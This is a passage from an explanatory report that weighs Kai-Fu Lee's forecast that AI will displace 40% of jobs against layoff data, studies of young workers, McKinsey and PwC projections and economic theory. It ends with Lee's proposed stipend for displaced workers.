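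Lee's forecast covers workers worldwide, and fewer than 5% of them are in the United States. But most of the detailed research on AI and employment is American, and American employers adopted the technology early.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 54,836 for all of 2025. Employment in the United States is about 163.6 million, so the 2026 cuts blamed on AI amount to 0.09% of jobs.

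The monthly count swings widely. It was 21,490 in April, about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. One company may account for most of the November jump. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said that month that it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in November among makers of consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based. If most of these are the same jobs, many of the people in November's count will keep their jobs for years.

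Employers also have a motive to attribute layoffs to AI, because automating makes a company look modern, whereas admitting that it hired too many people or lost customers makes it look badly run. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* mentions the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI. Critics call this kind of relabelling "AI washing".

An employer that honestly cites AI as the reason for job cuts may not have replaced the workers with AI. *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* (JBizNews, 2026) reports that Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts these cuts, said technology companies are moving the money for those jobs into AI, whether or not AI is taking over the work. A company that dismisses 1,000 people to pay for a data centre, for example, may cite AI as the reason, although no AI system does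 their work.

Many of the job cuts that employers blamed on AI in early 2026 would probably have happened anyway, with a different explanation, because the total was only slightly higher than in 2024. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Drives Highest Job Cuts in Technology Sector Since August 2024* (2026) gives 397,755 cuts for January to May 2026, about 3% more than the 385,859 in the same months of 2024. Employers blamed AI for tens of thousands of the 2026 cuts. Over the first 11 months of 2026, employers announced 692,510 cuts, 41% fewer than a year earlier, but 2024 is a fairer baseline because the federal government cut its workforce so heavily in 2025.

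The count can also be too low. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026, during a big push into AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. More importantly, a count of layoffs leaves out jobs that employers decide not to fill.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of unfilled posts concerns people at the start of their careers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, and two colleagues reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and puts the relative fall at 19%.

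The 13% and 19% figures are not directly comparable, because the 13% came from a statistical model that adjusts for changes affecting each firm as a whole, while the 19% is a plain comparison of two groups. The gap in the plain comparison was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in 11 months.

The data come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The researchers followed the same firms every month from January 2021, which gave them records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They divided occupations into five groups using the exposure scores by Eloundou and her colleagues. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The gap is the shortfall of the first result against the second:

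$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

This doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work as office clerks and 100 as care assistants, and a few years later the numbers are 90 and 110. The same formula gives a gap of 18%, although all 200 have jobs. Something similar seems to have happened at the ADP firms, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. They still did worse than every older age group, where employment grew.

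The firms hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but there is no sign that they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations rose by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% overall. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement.

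They also used Anthropic's records of conversations with its Claude models to study how people use AI in each occupation. Anthropic separates conversations in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user and the model work on it together. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over. In occupations where users mostly worked with the model, young people's employment did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 tended to rise.

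One possible reason is that new recruits rely mainly on knowledge from books and courses, which a language model also has. An experienced bookkeeper also knows things from doing the job, such as which supplier always sends the wrong invoice. If that is the explanation, older workers' jobs are safe only as long as AI lacks such knowledge, and Lee sells a product meant to give AI a company's internal data.

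### Other explanations for the gap

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and the pandemic had just disrupted schooling and office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one difference at a time.

| Adjustment | Relative fall in employment, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
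|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. Construction, one of the occupations that usually suffer when rates rise, has little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

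Adjusting for education matters much more. It halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is unclear whether this adjustment is right. It should be made if the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, but if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. Education can't be the whole explanation, because in occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers also fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed.

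The trend before ChatGPT is another problem. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise, and the other 17, nearly all of which came after November 2022, took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, but hiring of young people was already weakening in early 2023, when the best models could manage tasks of only a few minutes. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) raises the possibility that employers held back recruitment because of what they expected AI to do.

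ADP's customers are also larger than the average employer. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 2.2 points in a national survey by the US Census Bureau and 13.2 points at the ADP firms.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data to measure how much employment among 22- to 24-year-olds fell in industries exposed to generative AI relative to other industries, then subtracted the same measure for people aged 35 to 44. By late 2025, the relative decline for the younger group was about 16%. A similar calculation by occupation, using a survey that runs to September 2026, gave a 12% decline, but almost all of it disappeared when the researchers gave each occupation in each state equal weight.

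They then applied the same method to the American recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and found relative falls of 15.5% and 17.6%, which generative AI could not have caused. Firms that want to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people whatever the reason for saving.

After the earlier recessions, employment in exposed industries fell among older workers as well, but this time older workers' employment has held up. The United States also has not had a recession since 2020. These differences don't prove that AI is responsible, but they make an ordinary downturn a less convincing explanation. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but the ADP data can't show whether it accounts for a quarter of it or nearly all.

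### Denmark and the whole labour market

The American studies measure which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided this problem by surveying 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

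A 2025 study of chatbot use in 11 occupations found no effect on earnings or hours in any of them, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 1%. Chatbots saved their users about 3% of their working time. According to Meng and Chen, the 2026 version also found no fall in early-career employment linked to chatbot adoption.

However, comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss industry-level disruption, because that disruption eliminates jobs at firms that don't use AI. The method would also miss a general hiring freeze by employers waiting to see what AI can do. And chatbots in 2023 and 2024 were much less able to replace anyone than the agents that prompted Lee to raise his forecast.

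Meng and Chen describe other European research that also points to slower hiring. In France, employers hired fewer young people into permanent jobs highly exposed to AI, but also ended fewer of their contracts. According to a Swedish study, job protection laws can produce the same age pattern without AI because they make recent recruits the easiest to dismiss.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations instead. It measures the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If a town has 40 clerks and 60 nurses, and later 35 clerks and 65 nurses, the mix has changed by 5%. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a labour market that was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that in a June 2026 update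 the researchers still saw no connection between the use of AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than it had after earlier technologies such as the internet arrived.

| Study | Whom it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap by June 2026 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans of all ages in the same firms | 4% growth in the most exposed fifth, 6% overall |
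| Meng and Chen | Young and older Americans, in exposed and other industries | 16% relative fall, similar to two earlier recessions |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes who took up chatbots and Danes who did not | No effect on pay or hours |
| Yale Budget Lab | The American occupational mix now and after earlier technologies | No major disruption |

These results are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of employees at the ADP firms, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The difference between an 11% fall and a 10% rise is 21 points, so the shortfall is at most:

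$$0.10 \times 0.57 \times 0.21 \approx 0.012$$

That is 1.2% of all jobs, spread over more than three and a half years. It would hardly change Yale's measure, and it would barely raise unemployment if most of the young people found work elsewhere. The Danish workers in the survey already had jobs, so they were the least likely to be hurt by a slowdown in hiring.

### Ability without much effect

By November 2026 the best agent could complete 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, yet the effect on employment was small. Part of the explanation is that ADP's data end in June, and the best score published in July was 15.8%. Employers could not have reorganised by June around agents that developers had not yet released.

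Many workers and companies also use AI rarely or not at all. Nearly half of American workers use generative AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, but this includes people who occasionally ask for help with an email. In a 2024 survey that Wang and Wong cite, 24% of workers used it every week and 11% every day. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used any kind of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%, which makes the lack of an effect there more striking.

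If the accounts office saved the same 3% of its time as the Danish chatbot users, it would free 12 of its 400 weekly hours, or little more than an hour for each of its ten people. That is less than a third of one job, too little for a manager to cut a position, so the time probably goes into longer breaks or more careful work.

Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to replacing labour with AI, at least for some firms. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of individual businesses' spending, found that those most exposed to AI spent about three cents on it for each dollar of labour they replaced. According to the study, this doesn't show a fall in total employment, since businesses may spend the savings on other workers. If the saving is anywhere near that large for ordinary office work, most companies are passing up a great deal of money.

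### Lee's "step zero"

Lee blames chief executives. In Ganglani's article, he says that most of them treat AI like any other software, telling the head of the technology department to install it, giving it a budget and leaving it there. He calls this "a reasonable step zero", but says that companies "need to become AI native", meaning that they should rebuild their work around AI.

In the accounts office, step zero is giving all ten people a chatbot. Each of them writes emails faster, but invoices still pass from one desk to the next and wait for a signature at each. An AI-native office would let agents handle every routine invoice from arrival to payment and send people only the disputes. Both offices could use the same technology, but only the second would need far fewer people to do the same work.

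Lee's favourite comparison, electricity, supports him on this. Factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. But that took about 40 years from the 1880s, and Lee's 15-year forecast has only seven years left. AI should spread faster, because software needs no new buildings and a start-up can organise itself around AI agents from its first day.

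Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention two 2026 studies suggesting that AI-native start-ups employ fewer people than other start-ups, and that their staff are more technical and more senior. The lack of junior posts is consistent with the fall in hiring of people in their early twenties. But a small start-up doesn't displace workers until it takes business from a larger competitor, and ADP's data include few small firms.

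Among established companies, the evidence consists mostly of plans. Procter & Gamble's plan covers the next four years, and the insurer Allstate expects an AI efficiency programme to reduce its staff. Andy Challenger noticed in November that the employers citing AI were no longer just technology companies. He said they were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how the work gets done" (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). That sounds like the step after Lee's step zero, but it will take several years to see whether the jobs disappear.

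Lee's explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for him because he sells AI to chief executives. It is also hard to disprove, because any year without large job losses can count as another year of step zero. A fair test would compare staff numbers at firms that have reorganised around agents, at similar firms that have only installed them, and at the competitors of both. Without that comparison, slow management and unreliable agents explain the small effect on jobs equally well.

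### The pace that 40% would require

In its simplest reading, Lee's forecast is that AI will displace more than 40% of jobs by January 2034. In the United States, 40% of current employment is about 65 million jobs. Spread evenly over the 85 months from December 2026, that is 770,000 a month, or 9.2 million a year.

| Measure of American jobs | Jobs per month | Required pace as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
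| Displacement needed for 40% by January 2034 | 770,000 | – |
| Announced cuts blamed on AI, January–November 2026 | 12,900 | 60 |
| Announced cuts for any reason, January–November 2026 | 63,000 | 12 |
| Shortfall of young workers, if AI caused all of it | 46,000 | 17 |

The last row applies the upper limit of 1.2% to the whole country and spreads it over the 43 months to June 2026. This favors Lee's forecast because it counts young people as displaced even if they took a different job, and it assumes that all employers resemble ADP's customers. Even so, the displacement rate would have to rise immediately to 17 times that level to reach 40% by the deadline. Lee's forecast covers the whole world, where the faster rate would mean losing about 200 million jobs a year.

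In Wang and Wong's model, which is among the more pessimistic, employment falls by about 11.5% in the first five years, an average of 2.3 points a year. Lee's figure requires 5.6 points a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to Lee because the model measures net losses, but his rate is more than twice as high.

Employment could fall by 770,000 jobs a month without any extra layoffs. Roughly five million Americans leave or lose a job in an ordinary month, and employers replace most of them. If AI allowed employers to leave about one in seven of those posts empty, and nobody created new ones, 40% of jobs would be gone by the deadline. The slowdown in hiring of young people is an early and much smaller version of this.

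Displacement also needn't happen at an even pace. From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for 2.6 times as many job cuts as in the same months of 2025. If the annual number kept growing at that rate, the running total would pass 65 million in 2032. If it only doubled each year, the total by the end of 2033 would be about 39 million, or 24% of today's jobs. Whether Lee is right therefore depends on small differences in the growth rate, and one year of announcements, some of them doubtful, is far too little to estimate it.

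A better early sign would be the employment gap among young workers spreading to people in their thirties and forties, who hold many more of the jobs. That has not happened so far. Stanford's researchers plan to update their main results every month, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), so any spread should be visible long before 2034.

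## Whether new jobs will replace the ones lost

Even if AI displaces 65 million American jobs by 2034, unemployment could stay low, provided enough new jobs appear in time and the people who lost the old ones can do them. Lee has doubted since at least 2018 that this will happen.

IEEE Spectrum asked Lee that year about the view that AI will create new categories of job, as the industrial revolution did. Lee said he would agree "if we had enough time". He said earlier revolutions took a century or longer, which let people invent new jobs, but with AI "we have basically one generation". In an essay on the website of his investment firm, Sinovation Ventures, he considered the objection that employers would automate only parts of many jobs and move staff to other work. He thought this might delay the losses but wouldn't prevent them, and he called it "dangerous to assume" that technology would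 create enough new jobs again.

Past job creation offers a rough check on Lee's argument about speed. In *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. If those professions grew at a steady rate, they would have accounted for about 16% of jobs after 15 years and 25% after 25 years. The job losses Lee forecasts, 40% in "15 or 25 years", would be much faster.

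His worry is therefore reasonable, but displaced workers can also move into existing professions, such as nursing or building. If AI spreads faster than electricity did, new professions may appear faster too.

### How automation creates work

Acemoglu and his fellow economist Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used account of how automation affects employment. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, so people lose work. It also lowers costs, so customers buy more of the product or spend their savings on something else, and employers need more people for the tasks machines can't do. New tasks also appear that people do better than machines, as programming did after the invention of the computer.

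A simplified version, which leaves out other changes in productivity, is:

$$\text{human work needed} = \text{output} \times \text{share of tasks that people do}$$

If AI takes over 40% of the tasks that people do now, output has to grow by two-thirds to keep everyone employed, as in the accounts office. If new tasks bring the human share back up to 80%, output has to grow by only a quarter. The growth needed each year depends on how long the change takes:

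| Length of the change | Yearly growth needed with no new tasks | Yearly growth needed if the human share recovers to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 25 years | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 15 years | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 7 years (to January 2034) | 7.6% | 3.2% |

This growth would have to come on top of the growth needed to offset other gains in productivity, and the American economy usually grows by about 2% a year in total. The extra growth would be easy to achieve over a century, but it would take an extraordinary boom to achieve it in the seven years left of Lee's 15-year forecast. AI might cause such a boom, though Lee is right that the time available matters a great deal.

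Demand also grows more for some products than for others. Tawil gives the example of four self-checkout machines that replace four cashiers, with one employee overseeing the machines. The shop would need four times as much business to employ four people again, but shorter queues won't make customers buy four times as much food. Demand for software and medical care probably has much more room to grow. Law is harder to judge, and Tawil doubts that companies would sue twice as often if legal services cost half as much.

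Spreadsheets are a hopeful precedent for accounting jobs. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey Global Institute study, that spreadsheets do in seconds what took an accounting clerk a day before the late 1970s. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants remained, and their judgement became more valuable once calculation was quick. The US government expects the number of accountants to grow faster than average over the next decade.

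Studies of factory machinery have produced mixed results. Tawil cites one in which Finnish firms that adopted automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, as they used the machines to make new products. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced local employment and wages in the United States between 1990 and 2007. The results may differ partly because of what the researchers measured. A firm that automates can grow by taking customers from its competitors, and a study of local employment is more likely to include the competitors' job losses.

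AI has already created some jobs. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* tracks five American industries that build and equip data centres. Since 2023 they have added about 320,000 more jobs than expected from wider trends in construction and manufacturing. That exceeds the roughly 197,000 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025 and the first 11 months of 2026. However, some of the gains come from upgrades to the electricity grid and other factory building, and many of the new jobs will last only as long as the construction boom.

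Demand for people who can use AI is growing too. According to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), American job advertisements that ask for AI skills rose by 66% in 2025, to 2.8% of the total. But this figure also rises when employers start asking accountants to know how to use a chatbot, which doesn't create new jobs.

### If AI can do the new tasks too

Acemoglu and Restrepo's account is reassuring only if people are better than machines at enough of the new tasks. That used to be a safe assumption because each machine did a narrow range of work. A power loom couldn't repair itself or keep the mill's accounts. But a language model can attempt a new kind of office work as soon as someone describes it. If AI can do half the new tasks from the start, the economy has to create twice as many to employ the same number of people, or ten times as many if AI can do nine-tenths.

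Tawil expects companies to need people to test AI systems and monitor their work, but AI already does some of this. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, the agents had a second agent to criticise their drafts. Lee suggests a new job in which a person is responsible for a team of AI workers. AI is less likely to take that job, but there may be few such jobs.

AI also affects many occupations at once. A weaver who lost work to the power loom could look for a job that no machine did yet, but a bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal may find that AI already does that work too. In his 2018 interview, Lee predicted that many people would "learn the wrong job, and get displaced again".

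The economic principle of *comparative advantage* implies that people will still have something useful to do even if AI is better than them at everything. AI needs chips and electricity, and while these are scarce, it makes sense to use them where AI's advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. But the principle doesn't guarantee people a living wage. If AI can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2, with no shortage of computing power, an employer has little reason to pay a person more. Matthew Barnett, a start-up founder whom Tawil cites, guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years.

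The economists' account can hold for AI if demand grows quickly and people keep an advantage in enough well-paid work. Lee can be right if AI displaces people faster than the economy can create other work, or if it takes the new work as well.

### McKinsey's forecast to 2035

Ramírez and her colleagues modelled demand for labour in 22 groups of American occupations. In their main estimate, automation by AI and other technologies removes the equivalent of about 36 million full-time jobs by 2035, while growth creates more than 40 million (press reports usually say 41 million). The researchers describe these results as the output of a model under particular assumptions, not as measurements.

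In their model, not every automated hour is a lost hour of employment. They expect an ageing population and rising living standards to create jobs in hard-to-automate work such as healthcare. They also expect the AI boom and modernising infrastructure to add jobs, and allow for jobs that AI will create but nobody can yet imagine.

The 36 million displaced jobs are about 22% of American employment, whether the total is 163.6 million or the 165 million that BCG, another consulting firm, uses for January 2026. Lee's figure of 40% is nearly twice as high, and his deadline is earlier. Tawil cites a report in which Senator Bernie Sanders's office feared that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, or about 61%, in ten years.

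In November 2025, McKinsey put about 40% of American jobs in highly automatable categories but stressed that this was "not a forecast of job losses" (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The figure supports Lee's 2019 claim that 40% of jobs were "displaceable", at least for the United States. But McKinsey's estimate of displacement itself was little more than half as large.

McKinsey's 2026 study found that technology could automate more than half of American work hours by 2035, and about 80% in office and administrative support (Estrada, 2026). Dividing the 22% of jobs displaced by the 50% of hours that could be automated gives at most 0.44 jobs displaced for each job's worth of automatable hours. At that ratio, AI would have to be able to automate over 90% of work hours to displace 40% of jobs. That is close to the prediction, probably Lee's, that AI will be able to complete 90% of human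 tasks by 2028 or 2029. If he believes it, his 40% roughly fits McKinsey's view of how automation affects employment, and they disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do. The ratio might change, though, as AI takes over the last few tasks that keep a person in a job.

Many of the 41 million new jobs have little to do with AI, although *Fortune*'s headlines credit AI with creating them. An ageing population, for example, needs more nurses whether or not offices use AI agents. The forecast therefore better supports the claim that displaced workers could find other jobs than the claim that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys.

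For the same reason, the number of new jobs might not rise much if AI displaced more people than McKinsey expects. If AI displaced 65 million jobs and the economy still created 41 million, there would be 24 million fewer jobs, a fall of about 15%. That is within the 10% to 20% range Lee gave for net unemployment in his 2018 book. Greater automation would probably increase spending and so create more jobs, which makes 15% a pessimistic figure under these assumptions.

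### Moving from one job to another

Far fewer than 36 million people would have to change occupation, because new jobs in the same occupation would replace many of those lost. If AI does the work of 100 accountants while new business creates work for 90, only ten accountants have to change occupation. Ramírez and her colleagues estimate that about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, may need a new occupation by 2035. Their range is 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how much it reduces demand for labour.

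They judged each possible move by whether the new occupation has enough openings, how many of its skills the worker already has, whether pay would fall, and how long any legally required qualification takes. Only about one in seven workers could move with little or no retraining and no loss of pay. If that proportion applies to the 11 million, about 1.6 million people could do so. Almost half of the 11 million, or about five million, would face large skill gaps, take a pay cut or need extra qualifications.

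Moves into an entirely different field are the hardest. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about 770,000 people a year would need to make one, 3.6 times the historical average. (Lee's forecast requires AI to displace the same number of American jobs every month.) About 788,000 people a year made such moves between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage, so the pace is achievable, but it lasted only a few years. Low-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as high-paid ones to need a new occupation. They may also have to relocate, since 76% of the growing jobs can't be done remotely.

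Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, gives examples of how workers could change occupations. Dishwashers, whom Lee expected robots to replace, could become home health aides, but they have only about 20% of the required skills and would need a month of instruction. Most healthcare support jobs also pay badly. Packagers have about 52% of the skills needed for production fabrication and could move into it without a formal qualification, for noticeably better pay.

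An administrative assistant could become a project manager. Assistants already do the kinds of work that take up about 58% of a project manager's job, such as scheduling and coordinating. But many employers also want a degree and a professional certificate, which take years and cost thousands of dollars. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential, 38% by law and 47% only because employers prefer it, so companies could remove much of this obstacle themselves.

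But planning, scheduling and documenting decisions are also the sort of "left brain" work that Lee expects AI to take. Tawil includes project managers among the workers who could soon face steep competition from AI. An assistant who spends three years qualifying as a project manager could be training for the wrong job, as Lee warns. Moving to healthcare offers less attractive pay but is probably safer.

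### PwC's forecast for China

PwC's 2018 forecast for China also combines heavy displacement with a net gain in jobs. In PwC's *The net impact of AI and related technologies on jobs in China*, AI, robots and driverless vehicles displace 26% of Chinese jobs between 2017 and 2037, but higher productivity and spending create new jobs equal to 38%. (This is unrelated to the 38% of American jobs at high risk that Lee used in his book.)

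| Sector | Jobs displaced | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 72 million (21%) | 169 million (50%) | +97 million |
| Construction | 15 million (25%) | 29 million (48%) | +14 million |
| Industry | 59 million (36%) | 63 million (39%) | +4 million |
| Agriculture | 57 million (27%) | 35 million (16%) | −22 million |
| Total | 204 million (26%) | 297 million (38%) | +93 million |

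PwC forecast that the economy would create these jobs within 20 years, but Lee thought even a single generation was too short.

PwC's forecast of a net gain depends on services, where it expected machines to displace the smallest share of jobs. PwC made the forecast before language models could do much office work. If AI displaced nearly half of service jobs instead of 21%, and everything else in the table stayed the same, the net gain of 93 million jobs would disappear. McKinsey's forecast has a much smaller margin, with new jobs exceeding displaced ones by only about 3% of employment.

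### Two questions that divide the forecasters

Tawil traces most of the disagreement about AI and jobs to how soon AI will do most work tasks reliably and how much new work will appear. Those he calls "the alarmed" expect AI to reach that point within five to ten years and expect too few new jobs. "The patient" expect it to take more than ten years and think workers will move gradually into supervising AI and doing related tasks. "The excited" disagree about timing but think AI can create more work than it removes.

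| Forecaster | How soon AI does most tasks | New work | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee | Probably within a few years | Too slow | Sells AI agents |
| Dario Amodei | Within about five years in junior office jobs | Too little | Heads Anthropic |
| Vinod Khosla | Around 2030 | Too little | Invests in AI companies |
| Jensen Huang | Soon | Plenty | Heads the AI chipmaker Nvidia |
| Andrew Ng | Decades for all intellectual tasks | Plenty | Runs AI education businesses |
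| McKinsey | More than half of work hours by 2035 | 41 million American jobs | Advises companies on AI |
| Daron Acemoglu | More than ten years | Moderate | University economist |

Amodei forecasts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He first said this in May 2025, so the period ends in 2030. He told Axios then that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, and Tawil quotes him as saying he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs replacing all those lost. His forecast covers fewer jobs than Lee's, though it sounds more extreme. Even if one in seven American jobs were entry-level white-collar jobs, half of them would be only 7% of employment.

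Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, went further in 2025, predicting that AI would be able to do 80% of the work in most jobs within five years. The 80% refers to what AI could do rather than to jobs lost, but he also expects that people will eventually not need to work for money. Huang rejected Amodei's forecast the same year. He expects AI to change everyone's job, but argues that higher productivity leads to job losses only if companies run out of new ideas.

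Ng, who co-founded the online education company Coursera, gives a figure close to Lee's. In an interview that 虎嗅网 summarised in September 2026, he said AI could perhaps do 30% to 40% of the tasks in many jobs. But he doesn't expect a jobs apocalypse, because he thinks the other 60% or so becomes more valuable. He says good programmers are busier than before, since software projects that used to be too small to pay for themselves are now worth doing. His argument works well as long as the human share stays near 60%. If AI comes to do 90% of a programmer's tasks, demand for software will have to grow tenfold to keep the same number of programmers busy.

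Academic economists are closer to the patient view. In an early 2026 survey that Tawil cites, they expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 but did not, on average, expect "dramatically different economic outcomes". This suggests that their doubts are more about adoption and the wider economy than about what AI can do.

Some of the patient group's evidence is now out of date. The best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index had risen about tenfold by November 2026, after Tawil's paper came out in April. Scores have also risen on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) gives scores below 1% for the leading models, but Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% by November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The patient group's arguments about reliability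 and slow reorganisation have held up better.

Several forecasters changed their views during 2026, some expecting AI to have a larger effect and others a smaller one. Lee raised his estimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back, an argument Tawil uses for the patient side. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he instead expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft seemed to expect a smaller effect than before when he cited Acemoglu's 5%. McKinsey has also lowered its forecast, from 12 million Americans changing occupation by 2030, which it expected in 2023, to 11 million by 2035.

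Most of these people make money from AI, but that doesn't determine whether they are optimistic. Amodei and Huang both profit from its spread and disagree completely about jobs. Financial interests are easier to see in the remedies people favour. Ng tells workers to learn AI skills, which his companies teach, and Lee recommends the agents he sells.

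## Taxing AI wealth to support displaced workers

Lee doubts that new jobs will appear in time, so he wants governments to support the people who lose theirs. In the December 2026 interview he proposed taxing the wealth that AI creates and giving the revenue to displaced workers. "That balance sheet can work for most countries," Ganglani quotes him as saying. He conceded that poor countries would be in "a tough position" because they probably have no "AI tycoons to tax".

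He didn't say what the tax rate would be, how large the payment would be, or whether people would have to do anything to receive it. His earlier plans were more specific.

### The social investment stipend

In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2017 *New York Times* article, Lee called for high taxes on wealthy companies to fund a "conditional universal basic income". People in financial need would receive it if they trained for a new job or volunteered for a certain number of hours, for example by taking elderly people to the doctor.

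In his book *AI Superpowers*, Lee proposed paying people for the volunteering. Strategic Finance quotes his proposal for a "social investment stipend", a "decent government salary" for people who do care work, community service or education. McGregor reported that he wanted to fund it with heavy taxes on the companies and individuals who win the AI race. In WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), Lee said taxing the ultra-rich was probably the easiest method. He also expected some companies to make hundreds of billions of dollars in profit, and thought taxing the top slice of that would be fairly easy.

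A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Lee opposed it mainly because he thinks people need work as well as money. He told IEEE Spectrum that many people who received money in place of a job would feel that life had no meaning, which could lead to suicide and drug abuse. In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, he added that the idea's supporters in the technology industry imagine everyone would use the money to start again, as they would themselves. He thought most displaced workers wouldn't know what to spend it on because they couldn't tell which occupations would survive.

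The evidence so far is more favorable to basic income than Lee was. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reviews trials in which unconditional payments generally improved well-being and had little effect on how much people worked. But people in those trials could still look for ordinary jobs, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen in a town where AI had taken most of the office work.

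Lee's stipend makes the most sense for work that society needs but the market pays poorly for, such as looking after a frail neighbour. But it would be hard to run, because officials would have to decide whether caring for your own mother counts and check that people did the hours they claimed. If the stipend paid more than care home jobs, care homes would lose staff.

The stipend costs far less than a universal payment because it goes to fewer people. Giving each of about 340 million Americans the $10,000 mentioned in the basic income essay would cost $3.4 trillion a year.

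### What it would cost

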